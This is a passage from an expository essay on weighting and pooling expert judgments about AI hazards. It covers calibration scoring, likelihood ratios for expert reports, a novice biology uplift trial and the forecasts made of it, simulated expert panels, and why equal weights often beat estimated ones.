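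Organisers could instead ask each expert to predict what the others will recommend, hoping to learn how much they have in common. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* (2023) examines this for someone who doesn't know how the experts' information relates to the truth or to each other's. It compares rules by their worst-case regret, meaning the most they could fall short of someone who knew these relationships. If any relationship is possible, the predictions don't help, and by this measure no rule improves on always following the first expert. Better rules exist if the experts' information is independent given the truth.

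That is a very pessimistic standard. A decision maker who has any idea of how her experts work can do better than copy the first one she hears, but she does so by using what she knows about them, and no method of processing their answers can replace that knowledge.

### When one expert disagrees with the rest

The limit on learning is easy to miss because hierarchical models can handle outliers very well. *Strategic Expert Aggregation*, a 2026 paper, applies such a model to final offer arbitration, in which each side submits a number and the arbitrator must choose one of them. Before choosing its offer, a side asks several experts to estimate the settlement the arbitrator would prefer. The model gives each expert a bias and an error variance, and estimates both "from disagreement alone", without calibration questions.

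In simulations with one anomalous expert, this method reduced both average and worst-case regret by a factor of four to six compared with arithmetic pooling, geometric pooling and a version of Cooke's Classical model. The paper also gives an invented salary dispute in which one of five analysts is an outlier. Removing that analyst by hand would lower the team's recommended offer only from $7.57 million to $7.29 million, because the model had already discounted his opinion.

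But the model assumes that the experts' biases come from a normal distribution centred on zero. If we add $1 million to the arbitrator's preferred settlement and subtract $1 million from every expert's bias, the model fits the reports equally well. Only the priors can separate the two versions, and the prior for the biases favours the one in which they average about zero. So if four of five experts make the same mistake, they will look accurate and the fifth will look biased.

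So the simulations support discounting an outlier when the outlier is the one who is wrong. But on a panel about AI danger, the dissenter might be the only member who ran an experiment. The two low answers about the pump could come from the only experts who knew it had recently been raised above the flood level, or from two people who misunderstood the question. The decision maker would have to read their reasons to find out which.

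Disagreement among the other experts also makes the method less reliable. In the paper's high-disagreement scenario, intervals that should have contained the best offer 95% of the time did so only 86% of the time for one side and 83% for the other. The disagreement led the model to widen its intervals, but not enough.

### What agreement and disagreement are evidence of

When two experts give different estimates of the same quantity, at least one of them is wrong by at least half the difference. For example, if one estimate is 0.5 and the other is 1.5, at least one is off by 0.5 or more, whatever the true value is. Agreement doesn't limit how wrong the experts could be, because they could all be off by the same amount.

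The decision maker can estimate the size of the experts' individual errors from the scatter of their reports, but in the uplift example this has little effect on her uncertainty. If the ten reports still averaged 1.0 but had a standard deviation of only 0.1, and she lowered her estimate of the individual errors to match, her posterior standard deviation would fall from 0.46 to 0.45. If the reports instead had a standard deviation of 1, so that they ranged over several factors of ten, her posterior standard deviation would rise to 0.51. These changes are small because most of her uncertainty is about the experts' shared bias.

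Close agreement can make her less certain. Suppose she knows from other fields that experts' total errors on such questions have a standard deviation of about 0.7, but not how much of the error is shared. If the ten reports scatter by only 0.1, the errors specific to each expert must be small, so nearly all of the usual error must be shared. Her posterior mean is then 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.57. If the reports scatter by 0.7, almost none of the error is shared, and averaging removes most of it. Her posterior mean is then 0.94, with a standard deviation of 0.24.

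This result depends on her confidence in the figure of 0.7. If the question might be easier than most, agreement is partly a sign of that, and she should lower her estimate of the total error too. She will usually have to weigh the two explanations against each other. Experts who used different methods and had little contact are more likely to agree because the answer is clear, while experts who all worked from one evaluation would agree whether or not it was any good.

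Two experts can reasonably report probabilities of 5% and 60% for the same event if they have seen different evidence, and neither has made a mistake. Such disagreement is a sign that someone on the panel has information that others lack, and the decision maker's best response may be to find out what it is before she combines the probabilities.

*Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of expert judgment in clinical trials, discusses a proposal to split a divided panel into optimists and pessimists and keep a separate prior for each, but objects that the two priors could lead to conflicting conclusions. A decision maker can use that conflict. If she would protect the pump at any probability of failure above 5%, both groups' averages are above her threshold, and she can act without settling who is right. If she would protect it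 only above 20%, group 1's average of 0.41 is above the threshold and group 2's average of 0.10 is below it. The combined figure of 0.30 would lead her to act, but largely because the organisers invited eight people who reason one way and two who reason the other.

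## Where a likelihood could come from when AI hazards have no track record

If all of a panel's members share a bias, the decision maker can't detect it from their answers and has to learn about it elsewhere. In most fields she would look at how the experts did on calibration questions. For AI hazards she has only substitutes, none of which measures how accurate anyone is about catastrophic harm.

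### What a track record supplies

In Cooke's Classical model, experts answer calibration questions along with the real ones, usually giving a median and the lower and upper limits of a 90% range. If an expert's probabilities are accurate, then over 20 questions we expect one true value below the lower limit, nine between that limit and the median, nine between the median and the upper limit, and one above it. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the statistic that compares the actual counts with these:

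T = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p),

where N is the number of questions, p is the expected share of true values in each of the four intervals, and s is the actual share. The expert's accuracy score is the chance of a T at least this large if his probabilities are right, calculated from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The analyst multiplies it by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, drops experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off, and averages the remaining distributions in proportion to the products.

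The accuracy score falls quickly as misses accumulate. An expert whose ranges miss 6 of the 20 true values, three on each side, scores about 0.10 if the rest split evenly around his medians. One who misses 10, five on each side, scores about 0.0001, so with equally narrow ranges he would get less than 1/700 of the first expert's weight. Hartley and French report that in many applications most experts get no weight, and often a single expert gets all of it.

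They object that this wastes information. A consistently overconfident expert gets a low score, but someone who knows how overconfident he is could correct his ranges and use them. Hartley and French do this with inflation factors, a method they adapt from Clemen and Lichtendahl. For a factor a,

corrected lower limit = median − a × (median − lower limit)

corrected upper limit = median + a × (upper limit − median).

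If an expert gives a median of 10 with limits of 5 and 20, a factor of 2 doubles each limit's distance from the median, giving new limits of 0 and 30. A factor above 1 means the expert was overconfident, and the factor can differ between the two sides. In the normal model for quantities, doubling the width of a range quadruples the variance, so the expert's estimate gets a quarter as much weight relative to the decision maker's prior.

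To estimate the factors, she starts with a prior centred near 1 and updates it on the calibration questions. The model treats the experts' factors as draws from a common distribution, so an expert who has answered few questions gets a factor close to his colleagues'. The method does not correct the median. Hartley and French warn that with only three numbers per question, the result of correcting the median as well would depend almost entirely on the priors. The usual format therefore lets her correct an expert's stated uncertainty but not his tendency to estimate too high or too low, which would take five numbers per question.

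All this assumes that an expert errs in the same way on the calibration questions and the real ones. Hartley and French think this assumption holds when the expert answers both in one session, but not when the expert answers the calibration questions over a long period, because the expert could learn from mistakes and change. Perälä and colleagues need a weaker assumption because their model lets an expert's bias vary with the true value. When they tested the model on assessments of fish stocks, the experts' biases did vary in this way, and correcting them gave better estimates than the uncorrected assessments.

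This matters for AI hazards because any calibration data collected today will come from AI models that have not caused a catastrophe, so the cases all lie at one end of the scale. Suppose experts overestimate small effects and underestimate large ones. A decision maker who had measured their errors only on small effects would lower their estimate of a large one when she should raise it. She could use a model like that of Perälä and colleagues, but for effects much larger than any in her data, the estimated bias would mostly reflect her prior.

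### How far an untested expert can move a listener

Lund and Iyer (2024), in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations*, show how much depends on having performance data. In their example, a layperson called Alice wants to know whether a fingerprint on a doorknob came from a suspect. An expert answers "identification", "inconclusive" or "exclusion". Alice doesn't know how often he gives each answer for prints that match and for prints that don't. She assumes only that he has some skill, so that identifications favour a match, exclusions count against one, and inconclusive answers fall in between. She treats all rates that fit these assumptions as equally plausible.

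The expert reports an identification. Averaging over all the rates she considers possible, Alice puts the chance of that answer at 8/15 if the prints match and 2/15 if they don't, so her likelihood ratio is 4. The expert then shows her a large study in which examiners identified 3,663 of 5,969 matching pairs and wrongly identified 6 of 4,083 non-matching pairs. This raises her likelihood ratio to 358. The raw rates give about 418. Hers is lower because she in effect adds one imaginary case of each answer to the record, and one more false identification makes a difference when there were only six. If she started with a 10% probability that the prints match, the expert's report would raise it to 31% without the data and to nearly 98% with it.

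If the expert instead reports that his findings are a billion times more probable for matching prints than for non-matching ones, Alice's own likelihood ratio without performance data is only about 2. Even if she thinks he is honest, she doesn't know how often he would report such a number for prints that don't match. The figure of 2 depends on her prior beliefs about experts, which Lund and Iyer chose for convenience and do not recommend to anyone.

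A simpler case shows how much data a strong likelihood ratio requires. Suppose an expert on AI hazards either raises the alarm or doesn't, and the decision maker initially considers every false-alarm rate equally likely. After he has assessed n harmless AI models without a false alarm, she should put the chance of a false alarm on the next harmless model at 1/(n + 2). His alarm can't have a likelihood ratio above n + 2, even if he never misses a dangerous model. Ten harmless models would allow a ratio of at most 12, and a ratio of 100 would take 98. She could add to his record by having him assess small, old AI models, but an expert who raises no false alarms about those might still raise one about a powerful model.

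### Error rates from other fields

The decision maker could start from how well experts perform in general. In 33 professional studies since 2006 that used Cooke's model, 227 of 320 experts had accuracy scores below 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. This suggests that the prior for an inflation factor should be centred well above 1.

Suppose she takes 2 as a typical factor. An AI expert estimates that a model multiplies novices' chance of success by 4, with limits of 2 and 8. Because this is a multiplier, she doubles the width of the range on a log scale, which moves the limits to 1 and 16. The new lower limit of 1 means no uplift, a possibility the expert had all but ruled out.

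To use this factor, she has to assume that AI experts resemble the volcanologists, engineers and others in those studies, and that their questions are about as hard. Cooke, Mendel and Thijs gave some reason to doubt this in 1988, when they found that experts' performance on general-knowledge questions did not predict their performance on questions from their own field. If accuracy doesn't carry over between subjects for the same person, it may not carry over between professions either. An average over many fields is probably still a better starting point than assuming perfect calibration. But it can only help with the width of the ranges, because engineers' tendency to underestimate pressures is no evidence about whether AI experts overestimate danger.

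### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress are closer to the subject, and many of them resolve within a year or two. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected such forecasts. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, one of its reports, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, mentions that AI models' performance on benchmarks (standardised tests) has outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. A decision maker might conclude that AI experts are generally too cautious in their forecasts and raise the experts' estimates of danger to compensate.

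Even as a record of forecasting skill, though, these results contain less information than the same number of unrelated questions would. If AI advances faster than expected one year, forecasts of scores in mathematics, coding and biology will probably all be too low, even those of an expert who weighed the evidence perfectly.

Calleo studied the effect of related calibration questions in general. In simulations with such questions, the Classical model's accuracy score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, using a test meant to reject 5%. In three social-science studies, the 18 to 21 calibration questions were equivalent to only about 11 to 13 independent ones. If the correlation between every pair of questions is at least 0.25, adding more questions can never make the set equivalent to more than about 15 independent ones. Twenty benchmark forecasts that all resolve in the same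 year could therefore be a very short track record.

### A trial of uplift

The decision maker also needs to know whether people who misjudge benchmarks misjudge real-world uplift in the same direction. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that lets us check this. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading language models and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked by themselves on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had goals but no protocols, and the models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that would normally block some requests.

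The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI models having lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. Some results suggested a benefit. Participants with AI models did better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the procedures. The researchers also combined the tasks in an analysis designed after they had seen the data, and estimated that AI models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

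Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results before they were known. The table gives the median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete the core tasks. The last column divides the second figure by the first.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
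| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecast of 27% was too high for chance to explain the error. If 27% had been the true success rate with AI models, the chance that four or fewer of the 77 people would succeed was less than one in a million. The 12% forecast for the internet-only group may have been about right, because a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes among 76 people about 9% of the time.

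These results don't clearly favor asking superforecasters over virologists. The superforecasters were much closer on both success rates. But if the decision maker wants to know how many times more likely a novice is to succeed with AI models, the ratio of the virologists' medians, 1.3, is the closest of the three to the pooled estimate of 1.42. The trial was too small to rule out any of these ratios. Parry and colleagues also warn that the differences between the groups are noisy, and none of the comparisons they report reaches the usual 5% significance level.

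The trial provides a true value to compare the panel's answers with. On the log-odds scale, the panel's median was about 1.9 too high for the group with AI models and 0.7 too high for the other group. After learning the results, the respondents gave a median forecast of 7% for a repeat in 2026 with newer models. If the decision maker subtracted 1.9 from the log-odds of that forecast, she would get about 1% and would be correcting an error that they had already corrected themselves. Hartley and French foresaw this difficulty with experts who learn.

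The results also have to carry over to other AI models and other people. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the trial as a snapshot of mid-2025. The models it used were more than a year old by October 2026. The participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. A real attacker might have more time or skill, but would have to find materials and avoid attention.

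### From capability to harm

Forecasters underestimated AI models on benchmarks but overestimated them in the laboratory trial. A decision maker who used the benchmark results to correct for caution, and so raised the forecasters' predictions for the trial, would have made those predictions worse.

These errors can have opposite signs because a forecast of harm depends on separate judgments about how capable the AI model will be, how much that capability helps someone in practice, and how many people would try to misuse it. If the forecaster multiplies these together, the errors add on a logarithmic scale. For example, a panel that underestimates capability by a factor of 2 and overestimates the practical help by a factor of 3 will produce a forecast 1.5 times the correct value, ignoring any error in the number of attackers.

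A record of underestimating capability is some evidence that a panel will underestimate future harm, but errors in the other steps of the forecast can easily outweigh the error about capability. The record is even weaker evidence when a panel judges an existing AI model, because the panelists can look up the benchmark scores instead of forecasting them. Their accuracy then depends on how well they judge the step from those scores to harm.

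That step is very hard to check. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% assuming AI models had gained certain capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% if the true risk is 0.3% a year and 86% if it is 1.5%, so ten such years would favour the lower figure by a likelihood ratio of only 1.13.

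As a quicker check, Parry and colleagues looked at whether people who forecast the trial well also had different views about outbreaks. The 15 respondents who were most accurate across 12 questions gave a median probability of 0.18% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for all respondents. But the middle half of all estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, so accuracy on the trial accounts for very little of the disagreement about harm.

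The respondents thought the trial had some relevance. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their probability of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. When Parry and colleagues asked them to suppose that a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, their median probability rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. This implies that even such a dramatic result would have a likelihood ratio of only about 2.3 for an outbreak. A decision maker who agrees with them should expect correcting a panel's bias about trials to change her probability of catastrophe only modestly.

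### What the expert saw and what he wants

The decision maker can work out a likelihood from how an expert formed his opinion, without measuring his past errors. Suppose his only evidence is a test that a dangerous AI model passes 80% of the time and a harmless one 20% of the time. If he raises the alarm whenever a model passes, his alarm has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises her probability that the model is dangerous from 10% to 31%.

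Now suppose he works for a competitor, and would also raise the alarm after 30% of failed tests. The chance of an alarm is then 0.86 if the model is dangerous and 0.44 if it is harmless, so the likelihood ratio falls to just under 2 and an alarm raises her probability of danger only to 18%. He still reassures her only when the model has failed the test, so the ratio for a reassurance remains 0.25 and lowers her probability to 2.7%, as before.

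This approach also limits how far any expert can move her. As long as his report depends on the truth only through the evidence he saw, its likelihood ratio is a weighted average of the ratios of all the evidence that could have led him to give it:

LR(report) = Σ P(evidence | report, harmless) × LR(evidence).

An average can't be larger than its largest term, so an expert who has seen only this test can't justify a ratio above 4, however confident or distinguished he is.

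The Hong trial connects a common kind of evidence, benchmark scores, to a real outcome. Hong and colleagues chose AI models that did well on biology benchmarks, and note that leading models already outperform experts on some of them. Yet access to these models did not significantly increase the number of novices who completed the core tasks. High benchmark scores can evidently occur without a large uplift, so an alarm based on them alone should have a likelihood ratio closer to 1 than she might have assumed before the trial.

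Direct experience also affected participants' own opinions. Between the second week and the eighth, those with AI models came to think the models were helping them less, while those without became more convinced that they would have helped. A decision maker should therefore ask whether an expert has watched people use the model or has only heard about it.

Lund and Iyer would prefer performance data to this kind of reasoning. In their example, the expert's explanation of his method hardly affects Alice, because she can't tell from it how often he is wrong. The same objection applies to the test with rates of 80% and 20%, since somebody has to know those rates. Being uncertain about a test is still better than being uncertain about a person, because researchers can run the test on many AI models and improve it.

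### Mistakes that show without the truth

Some mistakes can be detected even when nobody knows the right answer. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change the risk from ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The experts received baseline figures for attacks without AI and estimated how factors such as the number of attackers would change if AI could solve benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. They answered twice, before and after a discussion.

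One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, which Murray and colleagues suspect he or she had ignored. Another gave the same answer for every benchmark task, although harder tasks should normally mean more capable attackers. Experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 1.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, as we might expect from people who know their colleagues disagree with them. For each expert, the correlation between distance from the average and width of the range was between 0.08 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

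These checks test how carefully people answered. The decision maker could reasonably assume a larger spread for an expert who overlooked the baseline, but she should ask him first, because he may have thought the baseline was wrong. Similarly, the expert with identical answers may have believed that AI made no difference to that factor. The correlation is even harder to interpret, because Murray and colleagues compute it as if all the experts had the same information. An expert who had run his own experiment should be confident precisely when he disagrees with the others, yet his confidence would count against him on this measure. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a group with high scores could still be far from the truth.

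### Simulated panels

Language models can play the part of experts, which makes it easy to ask a panel many questions with known answers. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave one language model several expert personas, which made estimates, read a summary of one another's reasons and revised their estimates. To measure accuracy, they took published results from three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one success rate at a time and asked five personas to predict it from the remaining results and from descriptions of the AI systems.

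With two leading language models from 2025, the correlation between predicted and actual success rates was between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for predicting the average of the other results. When Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names of the AI systems and the benchmarks, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.30, so the predictions clearly depended on that information. The panels' uncertainty estimates were less accurate. Their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

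A simulated panel can therefore have a track record, and a decision maker could use it to estimate the panel's inflation factors, but that record is about benchmark scores. Lorenz and Fritz point out that some quantities, such as the probability that an attacker with given skills succeeds against a given target, have no observable true value. For these, they compare simulated panels with human ones and find that the two agree on most questions. In the ransomware study by Murray and colleagues, the simulated experts' probability estimates were on average within 6% of the human ones, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

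Agreement between a language model's personas and human experts doesn't show that either panel is right, because a model that learned from the same literature as the experts may well share their biases. The personas probably also share errors with one another, so five of them may provide little more evidence than one.

A more modest use of the comparison with human panels is to find badly worded questions. Lorenz and Fritz traced a persistent gap between simulated and human answers about ransomware to an ambiguity in what the experts should take as given. With clearer instructions, the answers became consistent. A decision maker who saw only the original gap might have attributed it to unreliable experts.

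She could also ask a language model what each expert would probably report if the AI model were dangerous and if it were harmless. Those answers would be the likelihoods she needs. But accurate predictions of benchmark scores don't show that a language model can predict people's reports, especially in a situation that none of them has faced.

### The decision maker's own impression

If the decision maker has nothing else, she can rely on her impression of the expert, but she has to allow for being wrong about him. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to be excellent or useless. If he is excellent, he raises the alarm with probability 0.9 for a dangerous AI model and 0.01 for a harmless one, so his alarm has a likelihood ratio of 90. If he is useless, he raises it half the time in either case, so the ratio is 1.

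She has to average the chances of hearing an alarm before taking their ratio, instead of averaging the two likelihood ratios, 90 and 1. The average chance is 0.70 if the model is dangerous and 0.255 if it is harmless. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2.7, and an alarm raises her probability that the model is dangerous from 10% to 23%. The ratio is low because nearly all the false alarms she might hear would come from the useless version of the expert. Alice's doubts about the fingerprint examiner work in the same way.

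| Her confidence that the expert is excellent | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 | 23% |
| 90% | 14.6 | 62% |
| 100% | 90 | 91% |

Even if she is 90% confident in him, she should give his alarm less than a sixth of the weight it would have if she were certain. To be that confident in someone she has never seen tested, she would need to be a good judge of experts.

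## Beliefs about reliability compared with equal weights

A decision maker who doubts her ability to judge experts may prefer to weight them all equally. But equal weights give the right answer only if she holds some quite specific views about the experts, even though they seem not to require any.

### What equal weights assume

In the normal model for quantities, the experts' weights depend on the variances and covariances of their errors. Clemen and Winkler (1986) consider normal errors plausible because forecasts have many sources of error. If the errors average zero and the decision maker's own prior is flat, the weights are equal exactly when each expert's variance plus his covariances with all the others comes to the same total. Equal variances and equal correlations guarantee this, but it can also happen by coincidence. Suppose two colleagues' errors each have a variance of 1 and a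 correlation of 0.5 with each other, while an outsider's errors are independent of theirs and have a variance of 1.5. All three totals are 1.5, so the outsider gets the same weight as each colleague, although he is less accurate.

The other two assumptions are that the panel has no bias and that the decision maker knew nothing beforehand. Suppose four experts estimate how much an AI model raises novices' success rate, and their estimates average 30 percentage points. Each expert's errors have a standard deviation of 10, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5. If the decision maker's prior has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, her posterior mean is 22. If she also believes that such experts overestimate by 10 points on average, her posterior mean is 16. Both results differ from the panel's average of 30, even though she gives the four experts equal weight.

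Equal weights require stronger assumptions for a yes-or-no event than for a quantity. When a decision maker with a flat prior estimates a quantity, the correlation between equally reliable experts affects how certain she should be but not her estimate. For an event, the correlation changes the probability itself. If she would defer to each expert alone, she should adopt the geometric average only if the whole panel provides no more evidence than one expert.

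### Treating experts alike without averaging them

Experts are exchangeable if the decision maker has no reason to tell them apart, so swapping their reports would not change her posterior. She would have to reach the same posterior if A had said 60% and D had said 5%. She therefore can't give D's report extra weight because of who he is, but she doesn't have to average the reports or even give each one the same influence.

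Suppose three exchangeable experts estimate an effect at 10, 11 and 30 points. The decision maker has a flat prior and believes that each expert, independently, has a 90% chance of being careful, with a standard deviation of 1, and a 10% chance of being careless, with a standard deviation of 10. Her posterior mean is about 10.7, while the reports average 17. The report of 30 has almost no influence because it probably came from a careless expert, but she would have discounted it just as heavily if either of the other two had made it. In Weatherson's case of the two jars, the experts are also exchangeable, because a coin flip decides who is better informed, yet after hearing 40% and 80% the listener should adopt 80%.

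So "who counts more?" and "how far should I move?" are separate questions. For an event, she can use the earlier formula with a weighted average in place of the plain one:

posterior log-odds = L0 + k × (weighted average of the reported log-odds − L0),

where L0 is again her prior log-odds. The relative weights inside the bracket add up to 1 and settle who counts more, while k settles how far she moves. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis, gives Bayesian justifications for pooling rules of this kind, in which the experts' total weight need not be 1.

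The table applies the formula to the invented panel, again with a prior of 10%. When one expert counts double, he has 40% of the relative weight and each of the others has 20%.

| | k = 1 | k = 2.5 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (5%) counts double | 18% | 36% | 60% |
| All count equally | 23% | 58% | 86% |
| D (60%) counts double | 29% | 75% | 96% |

At k = 1, doubling A's or D's weight changes her probability by about 6 percentage points. Raising k from 1 to 2.5 with equal weights changes it by 35. Which expert deserves more weight may therefore matter less than how much the four have in common, which choosing equal weights doesn't settle. But when k is large, the choice of whom to favour also matters a lot.

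People seem to find the second question harder. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* describes an experiment in which participants averaged when combining other people's estimates but often ignored advice when revising their own, even though they had received identical feedback about past accuracy in both situations. A decision maker with a prior is also revising her own estimate, so she could treat her experts impartially and still change her estimate too little.

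### How often she must pick the better expert

A careful expert and an erratic one again estimate the same quantity. Their errors are unbiased and independent, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, and the decision maker has a flat prior. We can compare weights by the mean squared error of the combined estimate, which is its average squared distance from the truth.

Equal weights give (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25. The best weights are 0.8 for the better expert and 0.2 for the other, which give 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8. If she mistakes the worse expert for the better one and swaps these weights, she gets 0.2² × 1 + 0.8² × 4 = 2.6.

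So she can gain 0.45 by favouring the right expert and lose 1.35 by favouring the wrong one. If she picks the better expert with probability q and always gives her pick a weight of 0.8, her expected error is

0.8q + 2.6(1 − q) = 2.6 − 1.8q,

which is below 1.25 only if q is above 75%.

This threshold doesn't depend on the spreads in the example. For any two unbiased experts, whether or not their errors are correlated,

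mean squared error = smallest possible error + V(w − w*)²,

where w is the first expert's weight, w* is his best weight, and V is the variance of the difference between the two estimates. Reversing the best weights puts her twice as far from w* as equal weights would, so the extra error is four times as large. She can therefore afford to be wrong at most one time in four.

Following her pick and ignoring the other expert is riskier. In the example, her expected error would be 4 − 3q, so she would need to pick correctly about 92% of the time to beat the average. If the less accurate expert's spread were less than about 1.7 times the other's, the average would beat even the better expert, so skill in picking would not help her.

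### Admitting that the pick may be wrong

The threshold of 75% applies to someone who acts as if her pick were certainly the better expert. If she accepts that she picks the better expert only with probability q, the expected squared error of her pick is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 4, or 4 − 3q, and that of the other expert is 1 + 3q. Weighting each expert by the inverse of their expected squared error gives her pick a weight of (1 + 3q)/5.

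| Chance of picking the better expert | Weight if she admits doubt | Expected error if she admits doubt | Expected error if she acts as if certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.70 |
| 60% | 0.56 | 1.23 | 1.52 |
| 75% | 0.65 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A decision maker who admits doubt never expects to do worse than equal weights, because she can always choose a weight of 0.5, and does so when she has no idea which expert is better. This Bayesian argument for using beliefs about reliability is correct, but the expected gain is very small when those beliefs are weak. If she is 60% sure which expert is better, and is right that often, she improves on equal weights by less than 2%. If she felt certain but was still right only 60% of the time, her error would be 22% larger than with equal weights.

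In this example, she can beat equal weights without knowing q exactly, as long as she overstates her advantage over a coin flip by less than a factor of two. If she is right 60% of the time, she can believe she is right up to 70% of the time and still do better than equal weights. So the argument for using her beliefs depends on how well she judges her own ability to judge experts, and nobody can measure that without some track record.

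### Whether people can tell who is reliable

Organisers often judge experts' reliability by reputation or self-ratings. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), which models cyberattack risk, asks experts to estimate how effective security controls are and to rate their own expertise. It pools their estimates twice, once with equal weights and once with the self-ratings as multipliers. It then takes the mean and median of each pool and uses the lowest of the four values as a cautious estimate until there is observational data. Comparing the pools shows whether the weights change the result, but it can't show whether experts who rate themselves highly are more accurate.

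In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions. The experts largely agreed about who was good, and their ratings of themselves had a correlation of 0.85 with the average rating from their peers. But the rankings were a poor guide to actual performance. A decision maker who finds that everyone recommends the same expert may therefore have learned little more than that expert's reputation.

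Hemming, Hanea and colleagues report a similar result in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*. In the study they describe, 58 people answered 13 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef. Equal-weight averages within small groups were often more accurate and better calibrated than the median individual. Some individuals beat the average, but the researchers could not have identified them from credentials or demographic data.

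These findings suggest that q may be close to 50% when the decision maker knows only the experts' status, and her weights should then be nearly equal. The findings are less relevant to other reasons for favouring someone. If B has watched novices use the AI model and C has only read the developer's summary, she has a reason to think B is better informed that doesn't depend on either man's status. That reason still has to be good enough to justify the weight she gives it.

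*The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) proposes averaging the judgments of a small group of people who seem to be the best, as a compromise between relying on one expert and averaging everybody. In four studies, this did as well as averaging the whole crowd or better under a wide range of conditions, and people found it intuitively attractive. It is less risky than choosing one expert because a single bad choice gets only a share of the weight. But if the decision maker can't tell good experts from bad ones at all, a smaller group just means fewer independent errors to cancel out.

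### Why measured weights also disappoint

Forecasters have tried for decades to weight forecasts by past accuracy, which we might expect to work much better than weighting by reputation, but the results are surprisingly poor. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed the early literature and concluded that combining forecasts improves accuracy substantially, and that simple methods often work reasonably well compared with complex ones. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) credits James Stock and Mark Watson with naming the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004. The puzzle is that weights designed to minimise error repeatedly fail to beat a simple average, although they should. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, describes the same pattern.

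Part of the explanation is that estimated weights are unstable, which Winkler and Clemen studied in 1992 in *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*. Suppose two experts' errors have standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.8. The best weights are 0.92 and 0.08. If the standard deviations were equal, the best weights would be 0.5 and 0.5, and if they were swapped, the best weights would be 0.08 and 0.92. A handful of past questions isn't enough to distinguish these cases reliably. In the original example, the mean squared error is 1.00 with the best weights, 1.09 with equal weights, and 1.37 with the reversed weights, so the best weights improve on equal weights by less than the reversed weights fall short of them. At higher correlations, one of the best weights becomes negative.

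Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to error in estimating the weights from limited data. When the best weights are in fact equal, an estimate can only move the forecaster away from them. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, generalise this by treating the weight itself as random. If the weight w is independent of two unbiased forecasts, the mean squared error is

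error with the weight fixed at its average + variance of w × variance of the difference between the forecasts.

This also explains the error of 1.52 for the decision maker who feels certain but is right only 60% of the time. She gives the better expert a weight of 0.8 in 60% of cases and 0.2 in the rest, or 0.56 on average. A constant weight of 0.56 would give an error of 1.09, which is lower than the error from equal weights. But her weight has a variance of 0.0864 and the difference between the estimates has a variance of 5, so the variation adds 0.43 to her error. She favours the better expert on average, but her weights vary so much that she does worse than she would with equal weights.

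### How many past questions would be enough

The answer depends on how much the experts differ in reliability. The next table compares mean squared errors for two experts whose errors are normal, unbiased and independent. In the last column, the decision maker estimates each expert's variance from ten past questions and uses the estimates to set the weights.

| Standard deviations | Equal weights | Best weights | Weights estimated from ten questions |
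|---|---|---|---|
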